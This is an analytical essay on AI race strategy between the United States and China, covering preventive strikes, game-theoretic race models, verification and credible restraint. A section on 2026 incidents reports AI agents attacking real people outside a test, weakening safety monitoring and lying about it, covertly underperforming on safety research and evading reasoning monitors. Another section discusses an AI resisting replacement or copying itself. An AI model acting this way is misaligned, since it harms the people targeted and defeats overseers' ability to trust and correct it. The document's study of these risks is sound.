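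Israel's destruction of Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 is the most famous case and the most disputed. France, which had supplied the reactor, then refused to keep helping Iraq. But Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources to show that the raid led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme. The raid also pushed Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, so it may have delayed a weapon by some years. But Iraq was on the verge of being able to build nuclear weapons a decade later, when the Gulf War interrupted its programme. American bombers missed some of Iraq's nuclear facilities in that war because the United States didn't know about them.

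Israel's 2007 raid on a Syrian reactor at al-Kibar was more clearly successful. Syria bulldozed the ruins, and there is no public evidence that it built a replacement. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) explain why Iraq and Syria were unusually good targets. Each had concentrated its programme in one place and depended on foreign suppliers, whereas Iran had spread its facilities out and trained enough experts to rebuild them.

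Experts disagree about how far Stuxnet delayed Iran's programme. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*, the security company Kaspersky Lab thought it might have set Iran back five years or more. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, found the evidence inconclusive and suggested that Iran may even have benefited. Stuxnet probably broke about a ninth of the centrifuges at Natanz. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, noted that this model of centrifuge often failed anyway, though not usually in such numbers.

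The uranium figures support the sceptics' view. The Cato Institute reports that Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. It might have grown faster without Stuxnet, but an almost tenfold increase over those years is hard to reconcile with a five-year setback. Albright's institute later concluded, in a report quoted by the Iran Times, that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion in 2010 but had not delayed the build-up of uranium.

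In June 2025, American bombers hit Iran's main enrichment sites, including Fordow, which lies deep inside a mountain. President Trump said the sites had been "obliterated". The Pentagon's intelligence agency initially estimated that the raids had set back Iran's nuclear program by a few months, and the Pentagon later said one to two years. The raids did not settle the matter, and the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again eight months later.

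Advanced nuclear programmes have generally been the hardest to stop. In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that an attack may persuade a state with a small programme to give up, but can make a state that has already mastered the technology speed up. American and Chinese AI programmes are clearly advanced, with many sites, thousands of experts and a great deal of money. Kreps and Fuhrmann add that the successful attacks came well before the target was close to a weapon, which is also when an attacker has the weakest legal case. MAIM's proponents, by contrast, would have states save their heaviest attacks until a rival is close to superintelligence.

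The historical record also gives little reason to expect a nuclear-armed state to hold back if it is attacked. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* found that fear of retaliation did not generally stop states from attacking nuclear programmes that they saw as a serious threat. This supports MAIM's prediction that rivals will act, but almost none of the targets had nuclear weapons. According to *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, the Soviet Union seriously considered striking China's nuclear facilities during their 1969 border conflict, when China already had the bomb, but decided against it. Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona plant in 1991, but they landed nowhere near it.

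AI differs from uranium enrichment in two ways that make MAIM more likely to work. Very few factories make the best AI chips, so a state that lost a large number of them might wait longer for replacements than Iran waited for centrifuges. A short delay also matters more in a close race. Suppose the rival manages one attack every six months, and each sets the leader back three months. The leader then advances at half speed, and a rival that started seven months behind and kept up its full speed would draw level after 14 months.

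It probably couldn't, because the leader would sabotage it in return. Abecassis reports that in tabletop exercises about superintelligence, the two sides often sabotage each other and both carry on more slowly. He has yet to see even physical attacks halt AI development. He concludes that states should draw their lines much earlier, around chip factories and large concentrations of computing power, which outsiders can monitor. But such limits would affect the whole AI industry, and two governments that could accept them under threat might do better to negotiate them.

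### When pausing serves a state's own interest

Critics of a moratorium say states would cheat even if they all preferred a world without superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, replied that an American halt would give China an enormous advantage. It pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had just announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion.

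*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) models whether a state would benefit from cheating. Two states each choose whether to race or pause, and one of them eventually builds superintelligence. The result depends on five quantities.

- Δ is the gap in capability between the two states.
- σ is technological uncertainty. The larger it is, the less the gap decides who wins. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is 50 per cent when they are level.
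- s is the chance that the winner's system is safe. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so a racing winner has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.
- W is the winner's advantage. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, so the loser gets nothing when W = 1.
- C is the cost of a catastrophe, which falls on both states.

A state that races while the other pauses is more likely to win. If the two states are level and σ is 0.1, racing alone raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. The table shows what one state can expect from each combination of choices if the winner takes everything.

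| One state's expected payoff | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, the other pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, the other races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, the game critics of a moratorium have in mind. When C is 3, it becomes the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, in which a joint pause and a joint race are both stable. When C is 10, each state pauses even if the other races.

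A joint pause is stable if, for each state, C is at least W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−(1−s)/σ)) × L − 1, where L is that state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. For two level states, a joint pause becomes stable when C reaches about 1.6 and becomes the only stable outcome when C reaches about 8.9.

A clear lead makes a pause harder to begin, because the state behind has more to gain from cutting corners. If the leader would win 73 per cent of the time, C has to reach 2.8 before the state behind will pause. If the leader would win 90 per cent of the time, C has to reach 3.7. When C is between about 1 and 3.7, the leader pauses and the state behind races, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". A smaller prize makes a pause easier to begin. For two evenly matched states, lowering the prize, W, from 1 to 0.7 reduces the threshold from 1.6 to 0.8.

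The thresholds are encouragingly low for anyone who thinks human extinction is far worse than losing to a rival, but a government might not think so. When W = 1, setting C at zero means a catastrophe is no worse than a safe defeat, and leaders who expect defeat to destroy their regime may nearly agree. They may also doubt the 15 per cent figure, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. At 5 per cent, the threshold for two level states rises from 1.6 to 2.9.

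The model also makes a pause look easier than it would be. In the model, a pause removes all risk of catastrophe, and neither state can cheat a little or attack the other. Even a joint pause ends with one state winning, because there is no outcome in which nobody builds superintelligence. The model therefore describes two states that take as long as they need to build it safely, and a permanent ban would need a different model. Still, the model does refute the claim that self-interest must always lead to a race.

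Roussel and colleagues think that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would raise C. Much of their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, including President Biden's executive order on AI safety and a declaration on catastrophic risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in England. Since then, President Trump has revoked the order, and the British and American AI safety institutes have both dropped "safety" from their names. Public worry is easier to demonstrate, as a 2025 poll found that 64 per cent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until developers could show it was safe and controllable.

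### What governments and companies have agreed so far

The United States and China have begun to talk about limits. In September 2026, after a summit with China, Washington announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said, without giving details, that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

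The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said that both leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in every military decision made with AI. But Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. None of this yet limits how capable an AI system may be. An incident channel could still be valuable, because a government could use it to ask about a suspicious event before treating it as an attack.

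American companies have been more specific. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

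OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that gave every correct next word a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10, and a lower score is better. On 4 December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but criticised the measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that laboratories could easily game it, and that it would push them towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks.

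Two leading rivals are arguing over how to measure a limit rather than whether to have one. But a promise between them wouldn't bind Google or the many Chinese developers, and either company could abandon it if a competitor pulled ahead. The Chinese government would also want proof that the American companies were keeping to it.

### What inspectors would have to establish

Each side would first need to know roughly how many advanced chips the other has and where they are. Hendrycks and Khoja mention chips that can verify their own location and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. Inspectors could compare factory output and imports with what they found on site, but smuggled and domestically made chips would make the count uncertain. As Brundage argues, an agreement could survive a little unaccounted-for computing power.

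How much hidden computing power the parties can accept depends on how long a cheating country would need to complete a forbidden training run with it. Suppose the run would take three months on all of the country's chips. On a hidden 5 per cent of them, it would take five years, which gives inspectors plenty of time to find it. But if better algorithms halve the necessary computing power every year, a run begun three years later would take only seven and a half months on the same hidden chips. The parties would have to keep lowering the amount they accept, or restrict research on algorithms, which is much harder to inspect.

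Inspectors would also have to learn what the declared chips were doing, but companies would refuse to show their code and customers' data to a rival state. Inspectors might be able to detect a large training run from records of how heavily the chips were used, without seeing its contents. If the limit applied to capability, they would have to test the finished models as well, including those a company kept for its own use, and retest them as developers improved them. A developer might train a model to do badly on tests, so a single score like perplexity wouldn't be enough.

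An agreement would have to cover third states too, or companies could move their largest projects to data centres in the Gulf. Those states would have good reason to demand a say in return for letting inspectors in. They might not get one, since the United States and China could settle the terms between themselves and use their control of chips and models to impose them on everyone else.

A treaty needs some way to deal with violators, so it can't avoid threats entirely. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that countries enforcing a moratorium should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. But threats are safer after an agreement than before one, because the parties have settled what counts as a violation and have inspectors who can look for it. Under MAIM without an agreement, each government decides alone, on secret evidence, when its rival has gone too far. Agreed limits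 therefore look like the safest of the three approaches if inspections can be made to work, but also the least ready to use today.

| Approach | Incentive to strike first | Dependence on trust | Voice for third states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance by one state | High once the lead looks decisive, because a rival that waits may lose the ability to resist | Low during the race, but almost total afterwards, when nobody can hold the winner to its promises | Almost none, unless the winner chooses to consult them |
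| MAIM | Always present, because early sabotage is the policy and a false alarm could trigger it | Moderate. Rivals needn't believe each other's promises, but must expect attacks to stay limited | Little. Some would host the targets, and a few with strong cyber forces could make threats of their own |
| Agreed limits | Low while inspections work, but high if one side suspects a secret project near completion | High at first, and lower as inspections improve | Potentially the most, through votes and inspectors in a broad treaty, but little in a deal between Washington and Beijing |

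## Could the leading state control the system it relied on?

A state that chose a decisive lead over agreed limits would have to give its most dangerous task, stopping every rival project, to its newest AI system. Only a system well ahead of all others could do this, so nobody would have much experience using it.

### Why mistakes would cost more here

Developers find many of a model's faults by letting a few people use it and watching what goes wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model for long tasks revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring before restoring access.

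A government couldn't safely test a plan to disarm a nuclear power under real conditions. It could practise on simulated networks, but these would include only the defences their builders had thought of, and a trial against the real rival would be an attack. The operation would also be hard to reverse. A company can withdraw a chatbot that gives bad advice, but a government might learn that its attack on a rival's missile command had failed only when the rival launched its missiles.

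The system would need wide powers too, including access to foreign networks and permission to act before people could review its decisions. Developers normally train models to refuse to break into other people's computers, so the government would have to remove some safeguards.

These conditions make an error in the system's aims especially dangerous. As Rendall and colleagues explain, training rewards what a system does without revealing why, and many different aims can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a government trains a system to stop dangerous AI projects. The system might behave perfectly while rivals exist, then treat its owner's plan to replace it as another dangerous project. A superintelligence with almost any aim would have reason to prevent its own shutdown, perhaps by copying itself elsewhere or persuading people to leave it running. Rendall and colleagues also cite researcher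 Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it could send its code to a foreign government with little to lose and offer to help that government dominate the world, which would defeat the plan's purpose.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive lead would make a loss of control more likely and worse, though they take no position on how likely it is. A system that could defeat every foreign army could presumably defeat its owner's army too. To get ahead of all other armies and AI systems, it would probably have to improve extremely fast, so methods that controlled an earlier version might fail and researchers would have little time to find new ones. Advocates of the plan can't easily answer this argument by doubting that AI will become so powerful, because the plan requires AI that powerful.

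### Trading safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model how competition affects caution. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The model has five quantities.

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ. A large μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
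- s is the team's level of safety, from 0 to 1. It is also the chance that the team's AI will be safe if it wins.
- c − s is the team's score, and the highest score wins.
- e is enmity. A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if another team builds a safe AI.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, so it gains εse/μ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and lower safety makes that victory riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en), so teams choose that level of safety, or full safety if that figure is above 1.

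More enmity makes teams less safe because losing is worse. Adding rivals also makes them less safe, because each team is then less likely to win and so has less to lose by being reckless. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
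| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Information makes the race more dangerous in every row, because a team that knows it is weak will gamble to make up for it, and a leader that knows a rival is close will cut corners to stay ahead. The other patterns have exceptions. When enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. If skill matters enough and teams know only their own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that gambled.

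The result about information is a problem for anyone who wants inspections, but it applies to teams that have made no agreement. Armstrong and colleagues accept that an agreement could get the teams out of the race to the bottom, and that secrecy would make an agreement harder to reach.

The model probably exaggerates the conflict between safety and speed, since some safety work also makes a system more useful. But it may understate enmity. The highest level it allows is e = 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and some officials might think a rival's success would be worse. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from MAIM's proponents that the Cold War attitude "Better dead than Red" could return in an AI race.

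### The "suicide region"

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that governments may not slow down even if the possible disaster is very big, because a state that holds back would suffer the same disaster if its rival caused it.

Tan compares this with a nuclear first strike. Let V be the value of winning, I the cost of acting, D the damage if things go wrong, and p the chance that the strike succeeds. A state that waits gets zero, because deterrence holds. It therefore strikes only if pV − (1 − p)D − I is above zero, which means that V must be higher than

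V* = (I + (1 − p)D)/p.

The greater the damage, the larger the prize has to be.

In the AI race, p is the chance that the AI is safe. A state that deploys its AI first again gets pV − (1 − p)D − I. But Tan assumes that if the state waits, its rival will deploy instead and take the whole prize, leaving the state with −(1 − p)D. The expected damage is the same either way, so it cancels out, and the threshold is only V* = I/p.

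Suppose I is 1 and p is 80 per cent. Raising D from 10 to 100 raises the nuclear threshold from 3.75 to 26.25 but leaves the AI threshold at 1.25. With D at 100 and a prize worth 10, deploying the AI is worth 8 − 20 − 1 = −13, and letting the rival deploy is worth −20. Each state would therefore rather deploy than let the rival do so, although both would get zero if neither deployed. Tan calls the range of prizes between the two thresholds, here 1.25 to 26.25, the "suicide region", and it widens as D grows.

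This result depends on the assumption that waiting can't make the AI safer. In Tan's own model, safety improves with research time, so a state's restraint could reduce the danger if it gave the rival a reason to take longer. Let p′ be the chance that the AI is safe if the state waits. The threshold then becomes V* = (I + (p′ − p)D)/p, which again depends on the damage.

| Chance of a safe AI if the state waits (p′) | Threshold when D = 10 | Threshold when D = 100 |
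|---|---|---|
| 80% (waiting makes no difference) | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 81% | 1.38 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 13.75 |
| 100% (waiting removes all danger) | 3.75 | 26.25 |

The bottom row matches the nuclear thresholds. Tan's two formulas are therefore extreme cases of a single formula, and they differ because of what the rival is expected to do. Waiting wouldn't be safe for a nuclear-armed state either if it expected an attack any minute. With a prize of 10 and damage of 100, a state should hold back if doing so would raise the chance of a safe AI by more than seven percentage points.

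A larger disaster can also give a state more reason to hurry, if it thinks its rival is more careless than itself and p′ is therefore lower than p. At p′ = 75 per cent and D = 100, it would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. Tan calls this motive the "saviour premium". It is essentially the safety case for a decisive lead, and its weakness is that each state can believe the other is more careless.

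A plain-language version of the argument, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes Washington and Beijing as already trapped in the suicide region. They would be trapped only if each were nearly certain that the other would deploy even if it held back itself, and the evidence about China's aims doesn't support such certainty. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a severe enough catastrophe would make states pause, because a state that pauses might still win, and would then win safely.

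Tan's preferred remedies include sharing the prize. If the loser were sure of getting 40 per cent of it, the AI threshold in the example would rise from 1.25 to 6.25, and with an even split neither state would have any reason to hurry. But the loser would have to trust the winner to hand over that share.

### What AI systems did in 2026

On 28 July 2026, the security team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The institute had been testing the cyber skills of several models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. Mythos 5 acted outside the simulation and targeted real people. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI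 (2026) says this caused no real-world harm.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the model's 43 runs. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. These conditions are unusual for a commercial model but close to what the plan would require.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often concluded, for bad reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was worst in Mythos 5. This is a problem for a plan that would have to rely on simulated rehearsals, because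 the system must also recognise when it is no longer in a simulation.

In October, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this might be harmless persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

A month later, OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research, and about 16 per cent when presented with it as research to make AI more capable. The company linked the difference to the model's ethical doubts about some of the work, and its monitors mostly missed the underperformance. A leading state that paused to make its system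 safe would probably use AI for much of the research, so the pause might improve safety less than the state expected.

Monitoring may also be getting harder. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could, when testers told them to, evade the monitors that read their written reasoning. Overall, though, Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions. Transformer reports that Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said such monitoring "has no good substitute now". Astra also often recognised that it was being tested, which makes good test results less reassuring.

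The evidence on training is more encouraging. In a test based on an earlier hacking incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its normal safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra never did. Anthropic found that the biased reasoning behind Mythos 5's behaviour had declined over time across its released models, and that Mythos 5 was an outlier.

Some training even carries over to situations it didn't cover. In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero in a test that used quite different fictional dilemmas. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

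That finding matters because nobody can train a system on real examples of disarming a great power, so the plan needs good conduct to carry over from training to new situations. But Anthropic's own interpretability team wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and a superintelligence would face situations much further from its training than a fictional dilemma. Even a perfect test record proves little about rare failures, since a system that failed 3 per cent of the time would still have about a one-in-20 chance of passing all of 100 independent tests.

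### Who would give the orders

Even a perfectly obedient system has to obey someone. Katzke and Futerman point out that whoever controlled a system able to defeat foreign armies could also use it at home. Control might rest with a company's chief executive, the head of a government project or a few people in the security services. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup far more likely.

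Anyone trying to seize power today needs soldiers, police and officials to carry out orders, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. An AI that could do much of their work would remove this check. Courts and legislatures would keep their legal powers, but they depend on people to enforce their decisions. The American president already has sole authority to order a nuclear launch, but a superintelligence could help a leader arrest opponents or ignore a court, and nuclear weapons are of little use for either.

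Checks would be most likely to survive if they were built into the project before it succeeded. The law could require several institutions to approve any major operation, and independent staff could control the power supply and keep records that the commanders couldn't alter. Each safeguard would slow the system down, so the commanders would want exceptions for emergencies. In *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) use a small hand-worked model to show that emergency powers which look harmless when approved separately can together defeat a lawful order to stop.

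Katzke and Futerman want the system to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. This would protect the public from a bad commander, but somebody would have to decide in advance which orders the system should refuse. It could also be hard to tell a principled refusal from the start of a loss of control. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a fast, secret project would leave time for the public debate these choices need. Making the system more obedient would make it matter more who is in charge and whether anyone can remove them.

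### The third risk, and the case for a wide lead

Rendall and colleagues say that an AI race carries three risks. Two are familiar from earlier arms races: a state might lose, or it might provoke a war. The third is that humans lose control of the AI, in which case no state wins. Rendall and colleagues think international relations scholars have neglected this risk because those scholars have mostly studied narrow AI, which works only in particular areas.

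Rendall and colleagues don't claim that a loss of control is certain. They cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. That figure is weak evidence of catastrophe, since an AI could seek power without being able to keep it. James Fearon has asked how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that people can't yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that viruses were once hard to conceive of too, and that a threat can be real before anyone understands it. Their reply is a good reason to take the risk seriously, but it doesn't help much in estimating its size.

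Leopold Aschenbrenner replies that a wide lead would let a cautious state slow down and get safety right. Both models of racing partly support him. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when every team knows the others' capability, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a large enough lead allows full safety. Tan likewise finds that the leader can ignore the race and wait until its AI is safe enough if reliable inspections show that the rival is far from being able to deploy.

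Tan models the chance that this time would produce a safe system as p = 1 − e^(−λt), where t is the time spent on safety research and λ is how quickly it succeeds. If one year of research gave a 50 per cent chance, two years would give 75 per cent, and reaching 95 per cent would take more than four years. Seven months, the average gap between American and Chinese models, would give 33 per cent. If one year gave 90 per cent instead, seven months would give 74 per cent. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth, or whether the formula would hold during an intelligence explosion.

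A national lead also doesn't give each company room to slow down, because the leading American companies are much closer in capability to one another than to China. The government could merge their projects or make them all pause. Fewer competitors would usually mean less haste, but a merger would leave even fewer people in command of the system.

Tan warns that if the trailing state learned that the leader was about to deploy, it might rush out an unsafe system of its own. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes that China wouldn't attack first and that the United States could then intimidate or disarm it without unacceptable losses. They also doubt that Washington would use its lead to improve safety, because they think the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would have the right aims.

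They would prefer governments to share safety research, since no state benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that help prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing methods of controlling AI would be a harder decision, because a rival could also use them to make its own system more effective.

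## Could other states believe a promise of restraint?

Even if the leading state fully controlled its AI, other countries would have to worry about what it might order the AI to do. Patell and Guest examine whether the United States could ease that worry by promising restraint, which means deciding not to threaten its adversaries' survival even if its AI made that easy. A rival that believed the promise would have less reason to attack before the lead became decisive.

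### Why the promise is hard to believe

The further ahead the leader gets, the more it can gain by breaking its word. Patell and Guest call this the "power shift" problem. Losing a trillion dollars would hurt the United States today, but it might hardly matter to a country whose economy AI had made many times larger.

Governments also change, and so do the aims of the people in them, which Patell and Guest call the "type shift" problem. Nobody has ever held the power that a decisive lead would give, so even a cautious president's record is weak evidence of how that president would use it. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty shows how a promise can end without cheating. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences so that each could still retaliate. Thirty years later a different president decided that the treaty no longer suited the United States and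 withdrew, after giving the six months' notice it required.

Patell and Guest work out how much of this risk a rival can tolerate. Let c be the rival's loss from a preventive war, V its loss under a hostile dominant power, and p the chance that a restrained leader turns aggressive. The rival's expected loss from waiting is pV, so it should wait only if p is no more than c/V. With c at 4 and V at 40, the limit is 10 per cent. If each year brought a 5 per cent chance of an aggressive turn, the total risk would pass that limit in the third year, within a single presidential term. The formula assumes that an attack would certainly stop the leader, so a rival that doubted this could tolerate more risk.

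### What costly signals can achieve

A state can make its promise more believable by doing something that would not be worthwhile if it were lying. Patell and Guest consider four kinds of these "costly signals", using a list by the political scientist Kai Quek.

- Tying hands means making a promise costly to break. A president could publicly vow to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that voters and allies would object if the government went back on it.
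- Sunk costs are payments that a state makes at once and never recovers, whatever it does later. Part of the cost of mobilising an army is of this kind.
- Installment costs fall due later, again whatever the state does. The upkeep of a military base abroad is an example.
- Reducible costs are payments that a state makes at once but can recover through its later conduct. To show restraint, the leader could put down a deposit that it would lose if it broke its promise.

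Public vows are probably too weak on their own to make a promise of restraint believable. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country profited. Foreign governments usually punish a broken promise in their later dealings with the offender, but a state with a decisive lead might no longer need those dealings. Most leaders would rather be admired than hated, but the damage to their reputation looks small compared with what they would gain by breaking the promise.

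A simplified version of Patell and Guest's model shows why a deposit is better than a sunk cost. Suppose a restrained leader would gain nothing by dominating its rival, an aggressive leader would gain 10, and the rival can't tell which type it faces. The rival attacks unless the leader sends a signal, and the leader would lose 4 in the war. The signal is either a sunk cost of 3 or a deposit of 12.

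| What the leader does | Restrained, sunk cost | Aggressive, sunk cost | Restrained, deposit | Aggressive, deposit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends no signal, and the rival attacks | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Sends the signal and keeps its promise | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Sends the signal and breaks its promise | −3 | 7 | −12 | −2 |

The aggressive state accepts the sunk cost because it avoids a war, dominates its rival later and ends up 7 better off. A larger sunk cost doesn't help, because it would have to exceed 14 to deter the aggressive state, and a restrained state would choose war once the cost reached 4. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

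With the deposit, breaking the promise leaves the aggressive state 2 worse off than keeping it. The state will still put the deposit down, so the rival learns nothing about its intentions, but the rival doesn't need to know them. Any deposit of at least 10 has this effect.

An aggressive state would refuse to make the deposit only if leaving its lead unused seemed worse to it than war. Suppose it feared that others would catch up and counted this as a loss of 5. With a deposit of 16, it would get −5 by keeping its promise, −6 by breaking it and −4 by refusing and fighting. Its refusal would reveal its aims, but the two states would end up at war.

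### Where to keep the deposit

The deposit has to be as large as the gain from breaking the promise, and a decisive lead might be worth more than any sum Congress would approve. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

They also have to decide when the leader gets it back. If the date were fixed, an aggressive state could wait for it. Their most promising answer is to keep a large number of American AI chips in a country over which Washington has little control. American companies could use the chips remotely as long as Washington kept its promise, and the host could seize or destroy them if it didn't.

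A rival could check this arrangement fairly easily by sending people to count the chips. It would be harder to check that the United States hadn't built enough other chips at home to do without these. A later AI system that needed far less computing power would also make the deposit less valuable.

The worst problem is that the leader might take the chips back by force. If it had a 90 per cent chance of recovering the deposit, the deposit in the example would have to be at least 100 instead of 10. A state that can overpower everyone else combined could presumably overpower the host. Patell and Guest answer that the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack on the rival, so the leader would have to strike both at the same time. That makes breaking the promise harder, but this leader could strike every rival AI project at once, and one more target might not deter it.

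### Guarantees that remove the option

Patell and Guest also consider "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make it impossible or nearly impossible for the leader to destroy its adversaries later. A rival that was sure of such a guarantee wouldn't have to worry that the next American president might abandon restraint.

One approach is to build AI without the most threatening abilities, such as designing new superweapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks. Developers would have to suppress these abilities deliberately, because they tend to appear as models become more generally capable. Even then, a model that excelled only at science might invent something that upset the military balance.

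A rival would need proof that the known models lacked these abilities and that no secret models existed. Proving the second would require tracking most of the computing power in the United States. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, covers specialised AI chips but leaves open whether consumer graphics chips could be used to cheat.

A government could instead let its models keep their abilities but train them to refuse to violate another country's sovereignty. It could write this rule into the model specification, the document in which a developer sets out how a model should behave. The United States has already accepted the principle in the UN Charter and in its 1972 Shanghai Communiqué with China. Outsiders could read the rule but couldn't easily tell whether the model obeyed it. Users have often got models to do things they were trained to refuse, and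 anyone who holds a model's files can remove such training cheaply. A rival would therefore need evidence of how the developer trained the model and of every change since.

The rule would also have to carry over to the next model. Patell and Guest suggest that each system could refuse to help build any successor that lacks the same guarantee. They acknowledge that this would be extremely difficult and dangerous, since developers need to be able to correct a model's aims, and someone could use the same method to lock in bad ones.

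Rules built into chips would be harder to remove than rules in software. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a mechanism to AI chips that would act as a trusted third party between states, checking or enforcing agreed rules without revealing either side's secrets. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers how such chips could support a promise not to develop technology that undermines other states' nuclear deterrents. A ban on advanced missile defences would be relatively easy to check, but nobody can list in advance every invention that might make a first strike possible, so inspectors might eventually have to monitor a country's entire research system.

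A cheating state could also claim to have lost some of its chips and use them in a secret data centre. Chips with built-in limits would still block forbidden work there, but the state could build chips without the limits to replace them. The technology for such limits isn't ready either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that secure processing on AI chips still needs research and doesn't cover work spread across several chips, while the largest training runs use hundreds or thousands.

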